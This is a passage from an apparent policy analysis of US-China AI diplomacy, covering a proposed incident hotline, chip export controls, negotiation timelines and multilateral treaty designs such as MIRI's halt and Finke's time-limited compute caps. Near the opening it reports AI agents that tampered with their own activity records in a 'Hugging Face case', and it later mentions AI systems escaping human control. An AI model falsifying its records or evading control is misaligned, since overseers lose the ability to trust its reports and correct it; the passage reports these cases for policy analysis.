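An attacker could easily issue a simple denial too, so a denial changes little. A convincing message must include evidence that an attacker would find hard to fake or would not want to reveal, such as records of what the agents did and proof that the company has stopped them. Companies and intelligence agencies will want to keep much of this secret. The records may also be unreliable, as in the Hugging Face case, where the agents had tampered with them. The two governments could agree in advance on a short list of facts that each must hand over, so that they don't have to negotiate over secrets during a crisis.

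Someone must also answer the line, and Chinese officials have not always done so in past crises. Contacts between the two militaries were better in November 2026. Officers discussed crisis communication in Washington on the 2nd and 3rd and safety at sea in Shanghai from the 18th to the 20th, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

### What could close the window

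On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on advanced AI chips. Chinese companies cannot freely buy these chips, but they can rent computing power from foreign data centres that have them. The rule therefore requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. It took effect on the day the presidents met, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead.

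Bessent represents the United States in the AI dialogue, but he also wants tighter controls. He complained publicly that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain chips, and his department helped draft the new rule. Trump has been more cautious and has put off tougher limits, according to American media reports. China left chips out of its account of the Shenzhen meeting. Both presidents evidently wanted to keep the dispute out of the summit, but that will be harder if China retaliates.

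The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* thinks it would probably collapse sooner if China brought back its controls on rare earths, the metals that many electronic products need. In late November, Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* carried headlines about a new American plan for tariffs of up to 20% on China and other economies. The incident channel currently depends on the officials who negotiate over trade, but it would not need to depend on trade relations if it had its own staff and rules.

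The American midterm elections in November gave the Democrats control of Congress from January. Trump can still set up an incident channel without Congress, but Congress can pass laws on chips. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that Democrats were signalling a push for strict controls on the best AI chips. Some Democrats also want much stronger rules on AI at home. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A Congress that agreed with her might welcome limits on AI while making trade with China harder.

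Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that Trump's conduct in Shenzhen showed the elections had not changed his basic approach to China. That was only two weeks after the vote, and the new Congress had not yet met. The 1963 hotline agreement took about six months from proposal to signature. If an agreement on the AI channel took as long, counting from the Washington summit, the text would be ready in late March 2027, after the truce expires and the new Congress takes office.

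Beliefs about who leads in AI could help or hurt the talks. Chan thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead makes him more willing to approve discussions. But that confidence also gives him less reason to accept limits. In the earlier example of a race in which the winner gains 3 and the loser loses 5, a side refuses a ban if it puts its chance of winning above 62.5%. If Washington puts its chance at 80%, it expects to gain 1.4 from the race and refuses. If a Chinese breakthrough cut that estimate to 60%, Washington would expect to lose 0.2 and would accept the ban. But the same breakthrough could also make American officials more afraid of revealing anything to China, and so end the exchange of safety practices just as a limit on AI became more attractive.

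### How much more could they agree on?

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI. He expected them to keep competing while comparing methods for testing advanced models before release and discussing how to keep human judgment in charge (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University considers a conversation about risks the most realistic short-term goal. Such exchanges would make the incident channel more useful, because officials who know how the other side tests its models can judge its warnings more easily.

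Chris McGuire, who worked on the US National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. He argues that the United States leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees value in dialogue because it could help each side understand the risks and build some confidence. He therefore disagrees with Bessent mainly about what comes after the first exchanges.

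China describes the risks of AI as shared by both countries. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for a widely accepted framework for AI safety, with common ways to classify and test for risks and to share information about threats. The incident channel would also need common definitions, so that both governments report the same kinds of event. At the APEC summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said that AI had "some bad elements" and needed watching. A short bilateral list of incidents might satisfy both leaders, because it would give Xi shared definitions without creating the global body that Trump objects to.

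*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues against going further. They say Beijing wants AI arms control because American courts would enforce an agreement on American companies while the Chinese Communist Party let Chinese companies ignore it, and because a country that is behind gains when everyone else slows down. They also think verification would fail because the same model can draft a legal brief and plan a cyberattack, and inspectors would have nothing to count.

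The argument about slowing the leader depends on the argument about cheating. If China kept to a freeze, it would stay behind. Soviet leaders rejected an American proposal to freeze strategic weapons in 1964 for that reason. A freeze helps the country that is behind only if it can cheat, or if the agreement lets it catch up before the limits apply. So it matters most whether the United States could detect cheating. Dodge and Hochberg have a strong case on software, which is easy to copy and hide, but a weaker one on the data centres that train frontier models, because these are large buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity. These objections don't apply to an incident channel, which limits nothing, although China could still use it to learn about weaknesses in American systems.

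### Stalemate and delay

Neither government is in a hurting stalemate by Zartman's test. The United States expects to stay ahead and China expects to catch up, so the race is not deadlocked. The agent incidents embarrassed OpenAI, but the known victims were an American company and an Australian government portal, and neither superpower suffered serious harm. Xi describes AI as a danger that needs human control, while Trump calls it "almost completely good". Officials on both sides have the authority to commit their governments, which is one of the signs an observer would look for, but few say that an unrestrained race threatens their own country.

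Both governments also have reasons to wait. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) interprets Xi's aims in May as extending the trade truce and gaining time and strategic space. Bessent says China is trying to build its own chip industry and is "probably many years behind". If Beijing thinks it will close that gap, it will be reluctant to accept limits that keep it behind. Trump has said he is reluctant to add safeguards because he wants to protect the American lead. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar reasons to put off arms talks in the 1960s, when both also thought they would lose little by waiting.

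An incident channel avoids most of these obstacles because both sides can use it while continuing to race. They need only share a fear of being blamed for an accident or of mistaking one for an attack, and do not have to reach a painful deadlock first. A window for such a channel appears to be open, since both governments accepted nearly the same description of it in September. They have not yet shown that they would accept the same definition of an incident or the same disclosure rules, which are the parts most likely to divide them. There is no sign yet of a window for limits on frontier AI.

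Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News in early December that Xi would attend, Vesti reported. American officials had cut back the summit's agenda months earlier and saw it largely as a setting for that meeting, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026). Naming an office on each side to run the channel and publishing a list of the incidents it covers would be good evidence that the two leaders want it to work. Another general promise to keep AI under human control would be weaker evidence, because a government that only wanted to protect the trade truce could make it too.

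## Could a wider multilateral AI agreement be concluded in time?

A limit on frontier AI that bound only the United States and China would not last long. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. A lasting limit therefore needs more governments, and talks among many governments usually take longer.

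### What the existing forums can decide

The best-known forum is a series of AI summits. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The Paris summit of February 2025 replaced "safety" with "action" in its title, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its statement. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, reports that many attendees found the Paris summit closer to a trade show than a forum for managing AI. New Delhi hosted the next summit in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. The summits have no charter or permanent staff, so each host can change the agenda.

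In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which covers military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel summarises evidence but is not allowed to tell governments what to do.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Governments negotiated it in about two years and opened it for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, to enter into force. The United States signed in 2024, but China took no part in the talks. The treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national security and sets no limit on how capable an AI system may be.

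| Forum | What it can produce | Next meeting |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Non-binding declarations and company promises | Geneva, 2027 |
| UN scientific panel | A yearly summary of the evidence | Reports to the Global Dialogue |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion, which its chairs summarise | New York, 2027 |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding duties for states that ratify | A conference of the parties, once the treaty is in force |

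None of these forums has a mandate to negotiate limits on frontier AI. Governments would have to adopt one first, and the two most important, the United States and China, seem to be moving apart in the wider forums even as they talk to each other directly. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a July dialogue, describes this divide in its title.

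Participation is also uneven. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN count of membership in the seven most important international AI initiatives. The wealthy countries of the G7 belonged to all seven, while a hundred other states belonged to none. He writes that when governments discussed AI at a UN summit that year, they did not want an ambitious new institution and had no money for one.

### The red lines that governments did not draw

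In September 2025, experts called on governments to agree on AI red lines by the end of 2026. By early December 2026, governments had not done so. In October, Chesterman still called the lack of red lines the main gap in global AI governance, especially for systems that people could not control or contain.

Governments came closest to setting a red line on military uses. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons resembles one, but only two leaders made it and nobody can verify compliance. The new mandate on autonomous weapons mentions no prohibitions. Neither text addresses AI systems escaping human control, one of the experts' main concerns.

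Fifteen months was very little time to reach such an agreement. The landmine treaty took 14 months even with a sponsoring government, a draft and a weapon everyone could recognise. The red lines call had prominent signatories, but no government convened talks to turn it into a treaty. Its deadline therefore put no pressure on a reluctant state, because no other states were preparing to sign a treaty without it.

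### How long would a US-China agreement take?

In 2023 Oliver Guest, an AI governance researcher, estimated that the United States and China would need about four years to sign an agreement on rules for training powerful AI systems, and he put a 90% chance on it taking between two and eight years. His estimate starts from the point when alarm about extreme risks has spread so widely that drastic measures become possible.

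He based this on a weighted average of how long governments had negotiated five groups of earlier agreements:

| Group of agreements | Weight | Average negotiation (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on the main categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements between richer countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency | 20% | 9.4 |
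| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

The average is 4.5 years. Guest shortened it to four, mainly because he expected frightened leaders to hurry. Without the inspection agreements, the average falls to 3.3 years. The inspection agreements look least like a deal between two rivals over a technology both are racing to develop.

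The four-year estimate applies only if the two governments negotiate seriously and eventually succeed. Guest put the chance of that at about 40%, even after widespread alarm and a determined campaign for an agreement. If four years is the midpoint of his range, the chance of a signed agreement within four years of the alarm is about 20%. The 40% is his own judgement, because he found no good data on how often proposed agreements succeed. Kreps's dataset of proposed arms control agreements might provide some.

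Guest thought the most workable route was for the United States and its allies to agree informally among themselves and then negotiate a treaty with China. China would probably want American allies such as Britain included, because they might otherwise build the systems that China had agreed not to build. But if the allies proved hard to coordinate, he thought a bilateral deal would be easier.

An agreement would still take time to put into effect after it was signed. Guest gave a 70% chance that governments would be following it, formally or informally, within six months of signature. Another forecaster, who built on his work later in 2023, thought full oversight could take six to twelve months. They gave a 40% or higher chance of finishing in time, and a 60% chance that policymakers would be alarmed enough by 2026. Washington's conduct late that year shows little sign of such alarm.

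### How far could AI move in the meantime?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said the length of task that AI systems could complete at this rate was doubling roughly every four months.

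At that rate, four years is 12 doublings, or about a 4,000-fold increase. The 14 months that the landmine treaty took would bring three and a half doublings, or about an 11-fold increase. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, and METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) supports more than one:

| Doubling time | Growth in 14 months | Growth in four years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (the trend since 2024) | 28-fold | 87,000-fold |
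| 4 months | 11-fold | 4,000-fold |
| 7 months (roughly the trend since 2019) | 4-fold | 120-fold |

I would not plan a treaty around any of the figures in the last column.

In the spring of 2026, METR put one model at "at least 16 hours", and it has said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Four thousand times 16 hours is about 33 years of full-time work. Nobody has tasks that long to test a system on, and nobody knows whether the trend would continue that far.

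Forecasters also disagree about where the trend leads. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) used a different milestone, AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at mainly non-physical work. Among experts who expected this to happen this century, the median forecast was 2050. If Clark's milestone is reached by the end of 2028, a four-year negotiation that began now would finish too late. If the experts' median is right, governments would have time to try again even after more than one failed attempt.

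Even the slowest trend in the table is fast enough to cause trouble for negotiators. If systems can handle tasks a hundred times longer when a treaty is signed than when drafting began, the definitions in the first draft will probably be useless. The autonomous weapons talks show how slowly diplomats can move when nobody forces them to hurry. Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian ambassador, complained after the November conference that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). António Guterres, who had pressed for a deal on those weapons by 2026, leaves office as UN Secretary-General at the end of the year.

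### Halting before superintelligence

Scher and colleagues want governments to stop the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task. They believe that building it with current methods could lead to human extinction. Their treaty would limit the amount of computation used to train a system, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer:

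| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |

The limit is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the permitted maximum. People could keep using existing models, but any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

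The treaty would also ban research that makes AI more capable. This is its most controversial part, and it is included because a limit on computing power alone would weaken every year, including the years governments spent negotiating it. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After four years, developers would need only 1/81 as much, so a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²², barely enough to require monitoring.

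The United States and China would have to agree first. They would form the initial executive council and could add other members later. The agreement would have no end date. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips. As a last resort, members could use sabotage or military force against a state trying to build superintelligence. Fearon's argument suggests that governments would bargain for a long time over terms this demanding and permanent.

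Before any of this could work, governments would have to find the world's AI chips and track new ones, which they could begin doing now. Scher and colleagues also suggest research on tamper-resistant chips that reveal how someone is using them, trial inspections by satellite, and hotlines between American and Chinese officials. The incident channel announced in September 2026 is a start on the hotlines.

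Scher and colleagues also offer an illustrative sequence of steps. The two presidents would first issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential systems. Next, the governments would confidentially tell each other about their most important AI systems once a year, and give notice of large training runs. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept the full halt.

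### Agreeing now to pause later

A government that rejects a halt today might accept one that applies only if a system proves dangerous. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose such a treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Developers would need supervision to train a system with more than a set amount of computation. Government AI safety institutes would test it during training, and if they found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause.

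This design uses the veil of uncertainty. A government does not know whose system will fail a test, so it can accept the rule without giving up a particular project. But the leading country has more to fear, because its systems would probably reach a dangerous level first.

The United States and China would both have to join, and their institutes would have to trust each other's results. An institute may be able to examine the most sensitive parts of a system only in its own country, so each government would depend on the other country's testers to report a dangerous model developed there.

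The tests are the weak point. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues say in one place that the institutes must be convinced that a system poses no unacceptable risk, but they also say that development must pause if the institutes find such a risk. When the tests are inconclusive, which will often be the case, the first rule requires the developer to stop and the second lets it carry on. Negotiators would probably fight hardest over which rule to adopt.

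One idea in their review is to design tests that would persuade a sceptical politician. The researcher Luca Righetti gives the example of a randomised trial that measures whether an AI system helps non-experts make a biological weapon. If both governments agreed beforehand on what result would justify a pause, they would have less to argue about afterwards.

Some preparation can begin before better tests exist. Scholefield and colleagues think governments could already require security audits of AI companies, make cloud providers identify their customers, and set up a system for reporting harm. They suspect that the public and politicians will respond only to evidence of actual harm, so they also see incident reports as a way to build support for a treaty.

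### Limits with an exit

In a July 2026 paper on exit from an AI agreement, Lennart Finke assumes that members would accept limits sooner if they knew how the limits could end. Finke recommends restrictions on computation that apply immediately and last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions that developers and governments must meet before the limits are relaxed. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the limits by two years or let them lapse.

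This reverses the order governments used for the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them to research and cooperation but did not require emissions cuts, which the Montreal Protocol added two and a half years later, in 1987. AI may change too much in that time for the same order to work, so Finke would start with the restrictions and leave the exit conditions until later.

The NATO countries and China would sign first. Any of them could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because one large AI data centre took about four months to build. If a country outside the agreement started building one, the members would have time to respond before that country overtook them. MIRI's 12-month notice period would give the remaining members more warning but might make a nervous government less willing to join.

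A deadline has the same drawback here as in a body that decides by consensus, because a member that wanted the limits to end could reject every proposed condition and wait for year five. Finke suggests that a smaller group of members could approve the conditions, which would make stalling harder. But a great power might refuse to sign if others could decide the matter without it.

### When the laboratories ask to slow down

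On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of progress among the companies, and finally cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

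In this plan, companies act first and governments follow, which saves time because a company can admit an evaluator without a treaty. The plan also answers Chesterman's complaint that many AI governance proposals are addressed to an undefined "we", when a few private firms decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards.

The second step is much harder than the first because an agreement on pace requires each company to give up revenue and trust its rivals to do the same, whereas an evaluator inside a company does not slow it down. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported. Chinese companies would also have to take part, or the American ones would lose their lead. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they would prefer a slower pace but doubted that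 an international agreement was feasible, Finke notes.

Governments could use these statements in negotiations, since it is harder to argue that limits would ruin an industry when its leaders ask for them. So far the American government has chosen a lighter approach. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord does not limit the pace of development.

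The four proposals differ in what they need first and in what happens if the parties later fall out:

| Proposal | Who must agree first | What must exist beforehand | If the parties cannot agree later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | The United States and China | A record of where AI chips are, and inspectors | The halt continues |
| Conditional treaty | The United States and China | Tests that both sides trust | Unclear when tests are inconclusive |
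| Five-year limits | NATO countries and China | A way to check how much computation developers use | The limits end unless members extend them |
| Amodei's plan | Leading AI companies | Outside evaluators with access | Each company decides for itself |

### Arguments for waiting

Critics of an early treaty fear that it would fix the wrong rules. Chesterman cites the American limits on stem-cell research in 2001, which he says came too soon and caused the country to fall behind. AI rules could also become outdated. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the lowest regulated amount of computation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range, so they cannot all be right.

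Supporters reply that a treaty can let technical staff set the numerical limits. In MIRI's draft, a technical body could change the definitions and limits unless the executive council vetoed the change. Some researchers want to review such limits every couple of months. Another option is a framework convention, which sets general duties first and adds detailed protocols later. These approaches work if computing power remains a good measure of danger, but they would not keep a treaty effective if someone found a way to build powerful AI with little of it. Scher and colleagues accept this and use it as an argument for acting sooner.

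The methods for checking compliance are also unfinished. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible, followed by satellite and other remote monitoring, then inspections, and finally devices built into the chips. These devices would reveal the most about what a developer is doing, but they need more research and may require replacing chips already in use.

Early limits could rely on the simpler methods, because training a frontier model still takes thousands of specialised chips and a few companies make nearly all of them. Delay could make verification harder as chips spread and governments build secret facilities. MIRVs are a precedent, since satellites could have checked a ban on testing them but not a ban that came after the tests were over. But MIRI's draft has a gap, because its council must approve surprise inspections by consensus, so the United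 States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Negotiators could copy that rule, though in a council of two each member would have to accept every inspection the other requested.

A harder problem is that the leading states see no need for limits. Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations and the United Nations, for example, each followed a world war. He cites the Montreal Protocol as an example of swift action, but scientists broadly agreed about the ozone layer, and he sees no such consensus on AI.

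Scher and colleagues answer that leaders would act if they understood the danger. This is a prediction, and those leaders have already heard the warning, some of it from the heads of the companies concerned. Guest's reply is more practical. He thought alarm in only one of the two countries could be enough, because its government could offer the other something in return. The United States could relax its limits on chip exports, for example, but it would then be supplying the hardware it wanted to control. Neither reply gives a reason to expect a treaty soon, but both support preparing one, because a crisis might make governments willing to agree only briefly.

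Finally, governments might make better rules if they waited until they knew more, but as with weapons tests, much of the knowledge about dangerous AI systems would come from building them. Scher and colleagues point out that once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments must control everyone who can run it as well as everyone who might train another. That would require far more intrusive checks.

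Governments could also learn while limits are in force, which is the purpose of the five-year period in Finke's design. Researchers could study existing systems, and inspectors could find out which verification methods work. If the danger turned out to be small, the members would have given up several years of medical and economic benefits for nothing. A government that thinks catastrophe very unlikely will consider that loss too great, even if it is limited to five years.
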